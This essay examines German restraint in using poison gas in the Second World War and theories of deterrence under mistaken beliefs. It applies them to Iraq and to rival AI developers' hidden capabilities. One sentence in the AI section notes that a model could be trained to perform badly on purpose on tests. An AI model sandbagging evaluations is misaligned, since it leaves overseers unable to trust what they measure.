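In its early campaigns Germany was winning by speed, and gas would have slowed it down. Neighbouring units would have had to coordinate their movements before and during every attack, and might then have had to advance over ground they had poisoned themselves. Gas also needs central control, whereas the German army preferred to give its commanders a task and let them decide how to carry it out. An enemy who replied with mustard gas could have stopped the advance. In Russia, Ochsner wrote, the roads and railways were so bad that gas supplies would have strained the army's transport to breaking point.

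Germany also had too little gas. SIPRI cites a German estimate that 25,000 tons of mustard gas would have lasted about five months if Germany used it only in retaliation. At that rate, the 12,000 tons of all gases that Germany had in 1939 would have lasted less than two and a half months. American planners later wanted four times as much gas for first use as for retaliation. If the same ratio held for Germany, its stock would have run out in under three weeks, while the campaign in France took six.

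But the shortage was partly a choice. German gas factories averaged only 10 to 12 per cent of capacity during the war, and by 1944 the army had a six-month reserve of gas weapons. Shortages of raw materials limited production in the later years, but they don't explain why an army that wanted to use gas had not built up a larger stock when it could.

Legro (1994), in *Military Culture and Inadvertent Escalation in World War II*, suggests that the German army did not want to use gas. He argues that armed forces have settled beliefs about how to fight, and that these beliefs determine whether they treat an incident as an accident or as an excuse to escalate. In August 1940 German aircraft bombed London by mistake, against Hitler's orders. Britain, whose air force believed in strategic bombing, responded by bombing Berlin. The German army had favoured quick manoeuvre and encirclement since the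 nineteenth century. It remembered gas from the First World War as a weapon that hindered movement and let civilian chemists interfere in military affairs, so it did not want to turn a gas incident into a gas war.

Frederic Brown, whose 1968 study of restraints on chemical warfare SIPRI relies on heavily, also thought that armies' failure to accept gas as a normal weapon did more to prevent its use than fear of retaliation did. He was writing about American policy, so his conclusion may not hold for Germany, but a civilian expert who had worked closely on the German programme wrote that most German generals did not understand gas warfare and had not tried to. SIPRI takes a similar view of the war as a whole. It considers fear of retaliation a strong restraint but adds that "there was little for it to constrain", which in terms of the model means that B was usually small.

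A military historian writing for HistoryNet, who has no fully satisfactory answer himself, reports a simpler version of this idea from one of his students, an American army captain trained in chemical warfare. The captain thinks gas had no added value for Hitler because any advanced country could make it, so any advantage would soon have disappeared. This is plausible for mustard gas but less so for tabun, which only Germany had, unless Hitler expected the Allies to copy it quickly.

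The argument from mobility becomes much weaker after Germany lost the initiative in 1943, because contaminating abandoned ground with mustard gas is a good way for a retreating army to slow its enemy. By then, however, German fear of Allied bombers was growing. Together, mobility and the fear of bombing explain German restraint for most of the war, even without the mistaken belief that the Allies had nerve agents.

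### Stigma and Hitler's own gassing

None of this explains why gas in particular was such an effective threat. Submarine attacks on merchant ships and incendiary raids on cities also invited terrible retaliation, but the belligerents carried out both. Price and Tannenwald, in *Norms and Deterrence*, argue that gas was different because treaties and public declarations had set it apart as a weapon that states were not permitted to use. They find that scholars almost all agree on three reasons for restraint: mutual threats of retaliation, a general abhorrence of gas that public opinion and the Geneva Protocol reinforced, and armed forces that were not ready to use it. In their view, the stigma also helps explain this lack of readiness, because it kept gas from becoming a standard weapon.

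The fighting in France supports the idea that both sides saw gas as off limits. Neither side used even irritant gases there, though both had irritant shells that were known to work against tanks. American troops were reportedly willing to use irritant grenades against French civilians but not against German soldiers. This restraint seems to have come less from moral disgust than from a wish to avoid starting gas warfare with an enemy who could retaliate.

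Moral disgust cannot explain German restraint. The regime murdered people in gas chambers, and Schmaltz's *Chemical Weapons Research on Soldiers and Concentration Camp Inmates in Nazi Germany* examines criminal experiments with chemical weapons on prisoners at Sachsenhausen, Natzweiler and Neuengamme. But the stigma against gas could still have restrained Germany if its leaders expected their enemies to treat Germany's first use of gas as permission to use it everywhere. In that case, the stigma would have made reprisal more certain and so raised C.

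Meselson (1990), in *Chemical Weapons and Anti-Chemical Protection*, notes that belligerents used gas in only a few of the roughly 200 wars fought since 1918. Non-use is therefore normal and can usually be explained without reference to secret weapons. The figure is weak evidence about Germany, though, because many of those belligerents presumably had no gas to use.

Hitler's own experience of gas is the most popular explanation and the hardest to test. British mustard gas injured him on 14 October 1918, and SIPRI reports that he had a strong personal antipathy to gas, which German officers assumed would keep him from using it first. Some commentators say he refused to use gas to the end, but others think its horror might have attracted him in 1945, when he had chosen victory or destruction. His aversion therefore explains very little, since it could account for either decision.

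Hitler's aversion to gas did not rule out its use altogether. A British raid on Kassel in October 1943 killed more than 5,000 people, most of whom suffocated in the fires. The bodies had turned such strange colours that the Germans at first thought the British had dropped gas, and they took steps to retaliate until post-mortem examinations showed otherwise. Five months earlier, Ambros had told Hitler that tabun was probably known abroad. The episode is still weak evidence against the view that belief in Allied nerve agents restrained Germany, because a country that thinks a gas war has already begun can no longer avoid one by holding back.

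### Restraint by date and front

German restraint began before the belief that the Allies had nerve agents could have influenced it much. Legro recounts that in September 1939, Polish troops defending a bridge at Jasło used mustard gas and killed or injured several German soldiers. The German army assumed, correctly, that the Polish high command had not ordered the attack, though this seems to have been more a hope than a conclusion. When the Foreign Ministry wanted to use the incident for propaganda, General Franz Halder, the chief of the army general staff, stopped it.

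Germany had no stock of tabun at the time, but fear of Allied nerve agents could still have given it reason to avoid using any gas, since an enemy can answer mustard gas with something worse. The dates are stronger evidence against this explanation. SIPRI dates the belief that the Allies had nerve agents to 1940, whereas Ochsner traced the view that Germany had to avoid gas warfare to 1937 and 1938. The German army was therefore avoiding gas warfare at least two years before the earliest date anyone has given for the belief.

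German restraint on the eastern front is harder to explain by fear of bombers than by the belief that the Allies had nerve agents. In the summer of 1941 the German army received five reports that Soviet forces had used gas. Twelve soldiers had mustard gas wounds, but according to Legro the army conceded only that the Soviets might have dropped a single bomb, and let the matter rest. Fear for German cities can hardly have been the main reason for ignoring these casualties, because Soviet bombers were making only small raids on Germany and Churchill did not promise to retaliate on the Soviet Union's behalf until May 1942.

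The belief that the enemy had nerve agents could have contributed to German restraint on the eastern front, because German experts thought that the Soviet Union must have them. But the Germans had other reasons to fear Soviet gas. German intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union made at least 8,000 tons of war gases a month. German respirators also failed in severe cold, when the rubber hardened and no longer sealed against the face, and the valves froze. Ochsner attributed the restraint of 1941 and 1942 to speed and supply, which were problems a German commander could see every day. The evidence from the eastern front therefore does not rule out that the belief mattered, but it gives no positive reason to think so.

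The belief is more likely to have mattered in the spring of 1943. Germany had lost the initiative in the east, so gas no longer threatened to slow a German advance. Dyhernfurth was producing tabun, and the Allies did not yet have the upper hand in the air. The military benefit of using gas had probably risen, while the harm Germany could expect from retaliation was still lower than it would be a year later. Hitler also spoke to Ambros that spring, and the timing is the best argument for taking their conversation seriously. But Germany also had the most reason then to fear that the Allies would copy its nerve agents, and it would still have had that fear if it had learned that they had none.

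Germany also remained cautious after contact with Allied gas. Legro describes a German shell that hit an Allied store of chemical munitions at Anzio, in Italy, and sent a cloud of gas towards the German lines. The Allied commander told his German counterpart that it was an accident, and the German believed him, at a time when Germany had thousands of tons of tabun. (Legro dates this to 1943, but the Allies landed at Anzio in January 1944.) The story should be treated with some care because it comes from a British official who had worked on political warfare.

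The last months of the war are hard to account for under any explanation. The army gave its gas stocks priority on scarce transport so that no incident would give the Allies a pretext. On 18 April 1945 an accident at a depot in central Germany contaminated the area for twenty kilometres around. The armed forces proposed to stop moving the stocks and tell the Allies where they were, but Hitler refused. SIPRI mentions inconclusive evidence that he authorised the use of gas in these months. Brown suggested that officers may have failed to carry out the order, in which case their disobedience finally prevented a gas attack.

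Germany's belief that the Allies had nerve agents was a poor substitute for the fear of Allied mustard gas as a restraint on Germany, because the two fears weakened together. The more extreme party leaders did become less afraid of mustard gas. But nerve agents would have killed the same German civilians, and a leader who had given up on protecting them from mustard gas had no reason to worry about nerve agents.

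Other countries' behaviour also suggests that restraint did not require a belief in enemy nerve agents. Britain and the United States did not use gas against Germany, though they did not think it had nerve agents. The United States did not use gas against Japan either. By SIPRI's account, American intelligence thought Japan capable of using gas on landing troops and on civilians in China, Manchuria and Korea, so Price and Tannenwald overstate the case when they say that the United States faced no threat of retaliation. But these were fears of ordinary gas, and together with supply problems and declared American policy they were enough to restrain the United States.

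### The crowded beachhead

The argument that Germany's mistaken belief in Allied nerve agents restrained it requires only one occasion when gas offered so much that reprisals without nerve agents looked bearable. Normandy is the obvious candidate. In HistoryNet's account of Dinan's argument, half a million Allied troops crowded onto a narrow beachhead were a perfect target for gas. The US Army's textbook on the medical effects of chemical weapons, which Hot Air quotes, says that German nerve agents "would have been devastating and might have altered the outcome of that conflict".

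Ochsner thought gas could have closed whole stretches of the coast unless the Allies decontaminated them, and every vehicle and specialist they shipped over to do so would have taken the place of combat troops. He expected no technical difficulties. The head of the American chemical service wrote in 1946 that heavy gas attacks might have delayed the invasion by six months and given Germany time to complete its new V-weapons. He thought this might have been worth it for Germany even after the "terrific gas blow" that the Allies were ready to deliver.

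If he was right, B was greater than C for perhaps the only time in the war. If B was 18 and C was 15, with N and p as before, the expected loss is 19.8, and Germany is deterred from using gas only because it believes the Allies have nerve agents. But if C was 20, the belief made no difference. The argument therefore depends on whether German leaders thought losing the beaches would be worse than gas attacks on their cities, and the invasion of France is the one case where they could plausibly have thought so.

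SIPRI disagrees. It judges that by the time of the Normandy landings, fear of reprisal was strong enough to deter Germany, because the Allies controlled the air, had dropped any restraint in bombing cities, and seemed to have enough gas to kill enormous numbers of people over a long period. Germany overestimated what they had. This gives some support to the view that the mistaken belief explains German restraint, since it means that German mistakes about Allied gas did matter. But overestimating how much mustard gas the Allies could drop is a different mistake from thinking that they had nerve agents, and it would have been enough to deter Germany on its own.

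Dinan's version also overstates how helpless the Allies were. They could not have retaliated with tabun, but they were ready to use other gases. Germany also didn't need tabun to attack the beaches, since mustard gas could have done what General Bradley feared. The German monopoly therefore mattered less in Normandy than it might seem. If Hitler had learned that the Allies had no nerve agents, he would have had one less danger to consider, but he would still have had to expect 800 bomber loads of gas within two days.

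Germany also faced practical obstacles. It kept its gas weapons at home, and by June 1944 Allied bombing and sabotage had badly disrupted the transport system needed to carry them to Normandy. The gas had to arrive while the troops were still crowded together. Ochsner's confidence is hard to reconcile with this, unless he assumed that the army would have moved the weapons to France well before the landings. Germany would have had to decide to do that without knowing where the Allies would land.

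Gas on the beaches could still have killed a great many Allied troops. It is more doubtful that it could have changed the outcome of the war, because the Red Army was advancing in any case, and a six-month delay in the west might have prolonged the fighting until after the United States tested its first atomic bomb on 16 July 1945.

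## Deterrence by a weapon the rival may not have

The Allies had no nerve agents, but Germany's belief that they did may have made it slightly more cautious about using gas. Germany's own nerve agents deterred nobody. Both outcomes fit the theory of deterrence developed after the war. Thomas Schelling, the American economist whose books shaped that theory, and many later writers started from the premise that a threat works only through what the other side believes.

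Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, recalls Henry Kissinger's 1960 formula, in which deterrence is the product of capability, will and the enemy's belief in both, so that if any of them is zero, there is no deterrence. This explains why tabun did not deter the Allies, who did not believe Germany had it. The formula fits the German mistake poorly, because the Allies had no nerve agents and the product should have been zero. Capability matters to deterrence mainly because a real weapon is easier to believe in.

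*Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) illustrates the problem of the unknown weapon with Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove*. The Soviet Union has built a machine that will destroy all life on earth after any nuclear attack, but has not yet told anyone, so the machine fails to prevent the attack that sets it off. Germany had a stronger reason to keep tabun secret, because announcing it would have lost the advantage of surprise. The Soviets in the film could have announced their machine without making it any less destructive.

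A weaker force can also look stronger than its rival. In the later Cold War, Soviet designers crowded their warships' decks with missiles, guns and antennae, while American ships carried their missiles out of sight in the hull. Holmes, drawing on the strategist Edward Luttwak, writes that the American ships were better but looked less impressive. The Soviet navy could therefore intimidate observers even though it would probably have lost a battle.

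### Why enemies don't simply tell each other

Germany and the Allies could each have corrected the other's mistake with a few documents. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asks why enemies so rarely share what they know, given that war is costly and both sides would usually do better to settle beforehand what it would decide.

Suppose two states dispute $100, and a war would cost each $20. If both know their chances are even, each expects $30 from fighting, and both would do better with any split that gives each more than that. If both are certain of winning, each expects $80, and no split can give both that much. Fearon argues that fully rational leaders could disagree like this about who would win only if they had private information, meaning facts about its own strength or intentions that one side knows and the other cannot observe.

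Leaders could share this information, but they often have a reason to lie. In Fearon's model, a defender announces how hard it would fight, and a challenger then decides how much to seize from it. If the challenger took the announcement seriously, every defender, weak or strong, would say whatever led to the smallest seizure. The challenger would learn nothing, so it ignores the announcement. Similarly, in July 1914 Russia warned the German ambassador that it would not tolerate military measures against Serbia, but Germany's foreign secretary had already told his ambassador in London to expect "some blustering in St. Petersburg".

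A state may also want to hide its strength. Before the Russo-Japanese War began in 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff gave his country a fifty-fifty chance if it attacked at once. Japan had much better intelligence about Russian forces in the region and knew how much its own army had improved. If it could have convinced the Russians of this, they might have made concessions. But the Russians had no reason to believe a claim without evidence, and explaining how Japan planned to win would have helped them counter the plan.

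Germany had much the same problem with tabun. A convincing demonstration might have frightened Britain, but it would also have warned Allied soldiers to keep their respirators ready and given Allied chemists something to copy.

The Allies' conduct fits Fearon's theory less well. They had private information, that they had no nerve agents, but they never misrepresented it, and they did not know that anyone in Germany was asking whether they had them. Germany's mistake could evidently last for years without anyone having a motive to sustain it.

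### Errors that keep the peace

Most research on misperception concerns the wars it causes. In *War and Misperception*, Jervis (1988) distinguishes two patterns. In one, which he names after the Second World War, an aggressor underestimates how willing other states are to fight. In the other, the spiral model, two states that could have settled their differences exaggerate each other's hostility, and each confirms the other's fears by arming and making threats. He thinks war is especially likely when a state exaggerates a rival's hostility while underestimating the rival's strength.

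German experts overestimated Allied strength, which should have made them more cautious. Jervis suggests that pessimism of this kind may often have kept states at peace, although nobody could tell how often. Historians study conflicts more than peaceful relations, so they are much less likely to notice a mistake that prevents a war than one that starts a war. Germany's mistake is partly an exception because the war crimes trials produced testimony about the decision not to use gas.

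Jervis also writes that "fear, even unjustified fear, may make the world a little more tranquil". He was thinking of leaders who avoid nuclear crises because they exaggerate the danger of losing control of them. That fear is safer to rely on than Germany's was. Germany alone would have gained from learning the truth about Allied nerve agents, whereas American and Soviet leaders could both have learned that crises were easier to manage than they thought without either side gaining an obvious advantage.

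His work gives some reason to doubt that mirror-imaging caused the German mistake. He thinks leaders more often overlook the pressures on their opponents, including pressures their own country has created, than assume that their opponents are just like them. The captured Soviet gas masks fit this explanation better. A German specialist could have misread the masks just by forgetting how much the Soviet Union feared German gas, even if he didn't assume that Soviet chemists were like him.

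### How much doubt is enough

Allied nerve agents could deter Germany without Germany being sure that they existed. The earlier model had Germany using gas when B > C + pN, where B is its gain, C its loss from familiar gases, N the extra loss from Allied nerve agents, and p the chance, in German eyes, that the Allies had them. Solving for p gives the threshold belief above which Germany holds back:

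p > (B − C) / N

With B = 10, C = 6 and N = 8, the threshold is 4/8, or 0.5. The threshold falls as the imagined weapon becomes more terrible, so if N were 40, a 10 per cent chance would be enough to deter.

With the first set of numbers, the journals' silence alone would not have been enough to deter Germany. In the earlier illustration, an expert who saw few innocent reasons for the silence still put the chance that the Allies had a usable weapon at only 26 per cent. That chance would deter Germany only if N were above 15.

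This calculation does not depend on whether the weapon exists, so a government might try strategic ambiguity, deliberately leaving a rival unsure whether it has a capability. But B, C and N are the rival's own estimates, so the government is trying to keep the rival's belief above a threshold that it cannot observe.

### Who gains from leaving a rival unsure

Baliga and Sjöström (2008), in *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation*, work out when ambiguity is advantageous. In their model, a big power faces a small power that has no advanced weapons but can try to acquire them, at a cost and with some chance of failure. The small power then decides whether to admit inspectors, who never make mistakes, and after that the big power decides whether to attack.

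The big power's leader may be a dove, who never attacks, or a hawk, who attacks whether or not the small power is armed. He may also be an opportunist, who would attack an unarmed country but not one he knew to be armed, unless he thought its ruler was dangerous. There is a small chance that the small power's ruler is "crazy", meaning that he might share his weapons with terrorists.

If the big power always finds out whether the small power is armed, the small power always tries to arm, because any opportunist would attack it if it were unarmed. Without inspections, an opportunist has to guess. Some hold back, so the small power can sometimes avoid the cost of a weapons programme. Baliga and Sjöström call this "deterrence by doubt".

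The doubt has to be partly justified. If ordinary small powers never armed, more opportunists would attack, and arming would become worthwhile again. If attacks were very rare, a weapons programme would be a waste of money. When an ordinary ruler arms only some of the time, he must therefore be indifferent between arming and not arming, which means that

chance of attack × chance the programme succeeds × value of the weapon in a war = cost of the programme

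Suppose the programme costs 2, has a 50% chance of success and would yield a weapon worth 8 in a war. The chance of attack is then 2 ÷ (0.5 × 8), or one half, so a country that relies on its rival's doubt about whether it has the weapon can still be in considerable danger.

Doves and hawks in the big power never lose from ambiguity, and they gain whenever it discourages the small power from arming. They have already decided whether to attack, so information about its weapons is no use to them. Opportunists do want the information, but insisting on it encourages the small power to arm. If weapons are fairly expensive, ambiguity reduces arming so much that even opportunists prefer it. If weapons are cheap, the small power will probably arm anyway, and at least some opportunists do better with inspections. (If weapons are so expensive that an ordinary ruler would not arm even in full view, the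 conventional case for inspections is right.)

Ambiguity about whether the small power has the weapons protects it from less determined opportunists when it is unarmed. But ambiguity can hurt the small power when it is armed, because a more determined opportunist may attack by mistake when proof of the weapons would have stopped him.

The German case differs considerably from this model. Leaders in the model know the true odds, so if they think there is a 30 per cent chance that the small power is armed, it is armed in 30 per cent of such cases. German experts had no comparable check on their guesses, and no one in London or Washington was choosing how much doubt to leave them in. The model gives a government some reason to be vague about weapons it might have, but little reason to count on a rival being wrong.

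### When silence should reveal weakness

According to a well-known economic argument, doubt of this kind should not last. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version in 1981, about sellers who can prove the quality of their goods. The argument applies equally well to states that can prove their strength.

In a simple example, five states have strengths from one to five, and each wants its rivals to think it strong and can easily prove its strength. If all five keep quiet, a rival will assume that each has the average strength, three. The states with strengths of four and five therefore do better by proving theirs. A rival then knows that the silent states average only two, so the state with strength three proves its strength as well. The state with strength two then does the same, and only the weakest stays silent. Economists call this process, which lets rivals infer weakness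 from silence, unravelling.

By this argument, German experts should have taken Allied silence as a sign that the Allies had no nerve agents. Churchill was publicly threatening Germany with gas in 1942, and if he had something far deadlier than mustard gas, proving it would have made the threat more frightening. The experts supposedly took the silence as a sign that the Allies did have nerve agents, which makes sense only if disclosure would have harmed the Allies, as it would have harmed Germany.

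If a country would have much to lose by disclosing its weapons, it may say nothing whether or not it has nerve agents, so its silence isn't evidence that it has them.

Unravelling also requires the silent side to know what its rival wants to find out. A seller knows that buyers care about quality, but the Allies did not know that Hitler's advisers were drawing conclusions from Allied silence on organophosphates.

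Baliga and Sjöström give a different reason why unravelling can fail. In their model, a small power that reveals its weapons may make the big power suspect that the small power's ruler is dangerous, and so provoke the attack it wanted to deter. This could hardly have worried the Allies in 1943, since they were already at war with Germany.

### What states show and what they hide

In *Conceal or Reveal*, Green and Long (2020) try to predict when states will disclose secret capabilities despite the drawbacks. They argue that a state is more likely to reveal a capability when it could replace that capability and the rival may not be able to develop countermeasures.

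Their earlier essay has good examples from the Cold War. In the 1960s the United States tracked Soviet missile submarines very successfully but kept this secret, for fear that the Soviets would make their submarines quieter. A spy ring gave the secret away, the Soviets took countermeasures, and the Americans needed years to recover even part of the capability. In 1983, by contrast, after the Soviet Union shot down a Korean airliner, the Reagan administration revealed that it had intercepted Soviet air defence communications. The disclosure carried less risk because the United States had other ways of listening and the Soviet air defence forces were likely to resist an expensive change to their procedures.

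A state can sometimes reveal what a weapon does while hiding how it works. Green and Long think the United States did this with stealth aircraft in the 1980s, when it let the Soviets learn that the technology was real but apparently fed them false details. In 1988 the CIA had no evidence that the Soviets had found a way to counter stealth. Germany might have tried something similar with tabun, but a boast about a mysterious gas would have been one more of the many rumours that Allied intelligence already distrusted.

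On Green and Long's theory, Germany had good military reasons to hide tabun. It had no substitute ready, since sarin was barely in production, and Allied industry was well able to respond. If the Allies had possessed nerve agents, they would have had similar reasons to hide them from the German chemical industry. A German expert was therefore right to think that an Allied nerve agent programme would be secret. But he also needed to know how often journals stop publishing on a subject for harmless reasons, and the theory does not help with that.

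### Iraq before 2003

Saddam Hussein's Iraq tried to benefit from weapons it no longer had. The Iraq Survey Group, which searched for the weapons after the American-led invasion of 2003, concluded in *Regime Strategic Intent* (2004) that Iraq's chemical, biological and nuclear capability had been essentially destroyed in 1991. Saddam wanted to rebuild it once the United Nations lifted sanctions, mainly because of Iran.

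Saddam valued such weapons because of his experience in two wars. He believed that chemical weapons had stopped Iranian ground offensives in the war of 1980 to 1988, and that his arsenal had kept the American-led coalition from going further than freeing Kuwait in 1991. The second belief was doubtful, because the coalition had set out only to free Kuwait, and Saddam may have credited his arsenal with deterring an attack that nobody had planned.

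Charles Duelfer, who led the survey group, told the US Senate that Saddam had been deliberately ambiguous about whether Iraq had the weapons, chiefly to deter Iran. According to RFE/RL, the group also found that many senior Iraqi officers were unsure until late 2002 whether the weapons existed. Baliga and Sjöström cite an account in which Saddam told his inner circle that Iraq had none, then "flatly rejected" a suggestion that the regime remove all doubt, because he thought this would encourage his enemies to attack.

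Little evidence suggests that the ambiguity restrained Iran. Iran did not invade, but the former Iraqi army chief of staff told the survey group that Iran would have struggled to launch a large surprise attack anyway, and from 1998 Iraqi leaders saw it as a long-term danger rather than an imminent one. Whatever fear Iran had of Iraqi chemical weapons did not stop it from firing more than 60 missiles in April 2001 at a base of the MEK, an Iranian opposition group that Iraq sheltered.

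The ambiguity did more obvious harm in Iraq's dealings with the United States. According to Middle East Forum's *About Those Iraqi WMD*, Saddam decided in late 2002 to cooperate with the United Nations and show that Iraq had no banned weapons, to avoid giving President Bush an excuse for war. After years of Iraqi deception, the effort failed. His task was also harder than the one in the unravelling argument, because a country can prove it has a weapon by displaying one but has no equally simple way to prove it has none.

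Saddam's basic problem was that he had two audiences. *Strategic ambiguity about military capacity with multiple adversaries*, an article in the *Journal of Theoretical Politics*, models a country with one adversary that might attack if the country is weak and another that might attack first if the country is becoming strong. Whether ambiguity makes sense for such a country depends on how hawkish the two adversaries are and how good their intelligence is.

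Suppose that Iran would hold back if it saw at least a 30 per cent chance that Iraq had the weapons, and that the United States would invade if it saw more than a 60 per cent chance. Ambiguity would deter Iran without provoking an American invasion as long as both countries' estimates stayed between 30 and 60 per cent. If the terrorist attacks of 11 September 2001 lowered the American threshold to 20 per cent, no single level of doubt could achieve both aims. Saddam could have tried to give each country a different impression, but both could read the inspectors' reports.

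How far the ambiguity caused the invasion depends on what kind of leaders the Americans were. If they were hawks in Baliga and Sjöström's sense, they would have invaded Iraq even if they had known it was unarmed. Their public case for war was closer to that of another type the article describes, the "tough dove". Ambiguity is the wrong policy against a tough dove, who would leave an unarmed country alone but attack an armed one whose ruler might be reckless.

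The evidence about Saddam's motives has some of the same weaknesses as the evidence about Hitler's. The survey group found no written strategy for reviving the weapons programmes and relied heavily on interviews with prisoners, many of whom expected to be prosecuted. It could at least check what they said against captured documents and recordings of meetings.

### How restraint by mistake can fail

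Restraint that depends on a mistaken belief can end suddenly. One well-placed spy could have corrected Germany's belief that the Allies had nerve agents, and the Allies could not have protected that belief because they did not know Germany held it. A scientist in London could have weakened Germany's fear of nerve agents by publishing a frank article on organophosphates in 1943, without anyone noticing.

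Overestimating a rival can also start an arms race. *Arms Races and Negotiations* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2004) analyses two countries that would almost certainly both prefer to do without new weapons, but would each arm if the other did. There is a small chance that either country will arm regardless. Under some conditions, this small doubt makes an arms race certain. A country that was only just willing to stay unarmed arms as a precaution, which gives a slightly less worried country reason to arm too, and so on. If the initial doubt is small enough, talks can make an arms race very unlikely.

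The plan to expand tabun production, discussed at Hitler's conference with Ambros, shows that a country can be cautious about using a weapon while making more of it. If Germany's mistaken belief in Allied nerve agents made it less willing to use its own first, the belief may also have helped to justify producing the thousands of tons that Germany would have had available if it changed its mind.

Fear of a rival's weapons can even be a reason to strike first. Fearon compares the problem to two gunslingers who each prefer peace to a fight but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Suppose a state has a 70 per cent chance of winning if it attacks first and 40 per cent if it waits for the enemy to attack, and that each side loses the equivalent of a tenth of the stake by fighting. Attacking first is then worth 30 per cent of the stake, more than the 20 per cent the two sides together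 lose by fighting, so no peaceful settlement is safe from a surprise attack. Jervis adds that believing war is inevitable has a similar effect, because the choice is then between striking first and being struck first.

Gas gave Germany a smaller advantage of this kind, since using it first would not have destroyed the Allied stocks. But the model of German restraint has so far assumed that Germany would suffer no gas attacks if it held back. Suppose instead that it saw a chance h that the Allies would use gas anyway. Part of the loss from retaliation would then come whatever Germany did, so using gas first would pay if

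B > (1 − h)(C + pN)

This leaves out any gain to Germany from retaliating against an Allied attack. With B = 10 and the expected loss of 10.8 from the earlier example, Germany holds back if h is zero. If h is 10 per cent, the right-hand side falls to 9.72 and Germany attacks. The threshold is only a little over 7 per cent. The false alarm after the Kassel raid must briefly have raised German estimates of h far above that.

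### When the truth would do harm

Having inspectors confirm what each side has can remove a restraint that is saving lives, even though these weaknesses seem to favour such openness. If a neutral inspector had proved to Hitler in 1943 that the Allies had no nerve agents, and if B really was 10 and C only 6, the proof would have started a gas war.

Baliga and Sjöström reach a similar conclusion about inspections in peacetime. In their model, a big power cannot credibly promise to leave a small power alone after inspectors have shown it to be unarmed, so the small power has a reason to arm before the inspectors arrive. Demands for inspections always increase the risk of proliferation in the model, even though the inspectors are perfect and cost almost nothing.

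This objection to disclosure is sound, but it applies only while deterrence depends on the rival's mistake, and for much of the war Germany probably had enough other reasons not to use gas. A government that suspects that its rival overestimates it can also use the time before the truth comes out to raise C or lower B by honest means.

Jervis recommends policies that will not fail disastrously even if the assumptions behind them are wrong. The Allies had such a policy against German gas because their respirators and gas bombs did not depend on what Germany believed about nerve agents. They adopted this policy without knowing about tabun.

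## Uncertain capabilities and restraint between rival AI systems

Rivals in artificial intelligence (AI) also know little about each other's most advanced work, so one might hold back for fear of a capability the other does not have. How likely that is depends on who the rivals are.

States can threaten one another with sabotage or force, so deterrence applies to them in its usual sense. Most claims about states are arguments by analogy with nuclear weapons. Companies cannot lawfully attack each other's computers, and a company unsure about a competitor mainly has to decide how much safety work to skip in order to win. Researchers have studied that decision with mathematical models, some of which also cover states. AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, may one day bargain or fight for states or companies. The evidence about these agents consists of theorems and experiments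 with simulated crises. None of this research documents a state or company that held back because it overestimated a rival's AI.

### Why AI capabilities are hard to read

Outsiders often cannot use a company's strongest model, and even a released model may have some of its abilities withheld. OpenAI said at the start of September 2026 that its forthcoming model Astra had reached a "critical" threshold in cybersecurity. According to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026), the company planned to limit the strongest of these capabilities to trusted testers at first. A competitor who tried only the public version would have underestimated Astra, although the announcement was a good indication that the model could do more.

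Such announcements are hard for a rival to interpret because companies have several audiences, and the rival has to guess which one a company had in mind. Axios describes OpenAI and Anthropic, which both hoped to go public soon, as trying to persuade investors that they were growing fast and governments that their models were not too dangerous. Saddam Hussein had a similar problem in addressing both Iran and the United States.

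Developers can also misjudge their own models. Schrader learned what tabun did to people when he spilled a drop, but an AI model may show no sign of an ability until someone gives it the right task and enough computing power. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that at least three companies told the US government they were progressing much faster than expected on the mathematics behind encryption. They had not broken it but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. A test that used less computing power would have missed this. A developer could also train a model to do badly on purpose. A low score is therefore much weaker evidence about a model's abilities than a high one.

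Good spies would solve only part of the problem. A spy who had stolen every internal report from these companies a year earlier would have learned the companies' own forecasts, which were too low.

An AI developer that wanted to prove its strength could demonstrate some abilities more easily than others. *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), a post on a cryptography blog, contrasts two attacks that Anthropic found with AI. One breaks a weakened version of a digital signature scheme called HAWK in a few hours, so anyone can run the code and see that it works. The other only speeds up an attack on a widely used cipher, AES, and experts have to check the argument. Even if a computer has checked a proof, experts still have to judge whether the theorem was stated correctly. An ability that a company only expects to gain by buying more computing power is even harder to prove, because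 the company can't demonstrate it yet.

### The cryptography findings of 2026

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI published a joint statement about weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). Researchers at the two companies had found the weaknesses separately while testing unreleased models. The companies said they posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the new American standards for encryption meant to withstand quantum computers. The companies had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery.

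The US government had asked the companies to pause this work, though VandeHei says it is unclear whether all of them did. Some intelligence officials feared that China could steal the results. VandeHei says the findings had stayed secret for months.

Anyone outside these companies had to interpret that silence much as German experts had to interpret the Allied journals. Aaronson (2026), a computer scientist, described the difficulty in *Now It Can Be Told* on 30 November, five days before the joint statement. He had heard that Anthropic was about to publish a different cryptographic result, but he wrote that he had no specific information about any imminent danger to current encryption. He had also heard a huge number of rumours that he could neither trace to their source nor entirely dismiss.

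Many of the rumours may have come from Aaronson himself. The blogger Zvi (2026), in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, thinks that much of the early talk misinterpreted an earlier post in which Aaronson had predicted the companies were almost certainly "sitting on one or more bombshells". Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 30 per cent chance of a secret finding, and that a rumour is three times as likely if the finding exists. One rumour raises the chance to about 56 per cent. Three independent rumours would raise it to 92 per cent, but three people repeating the same blog post should leave it at 56.

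The rumours were partly right, as the companies did have undisclosed findings. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*, quotes Ollie Whitehouse, a British cybersecurity official, who called the discovery new and valid. But Zvi notes that many other rumours were unfounded and that talk of "cracked" encryption was exaggerated.

The published record was a poor guide to what the companies were holding back. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) openly described the attacks on HAWK and AES and said that neither affected any system in use. If a company publishes its harmless results and withholds the dangerous ones, its publications will make it look less dangerous than it is. An outsider who knows this should raise their estimate of the danger, but has no good way of telling by how much.

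The joint statement revealed more than the Allied journals did. A rival could learn from it that the weaknesses exist, that they lie in the underlying mathematics and that AI can find them. It could also look for them in the older systems, because the companies said that the new standards do not have them. The United States had handled stealth aircraft in much the same way. The companies wanted to give defenders time to change their encryption and showed no sign of meaning to deter anyone.

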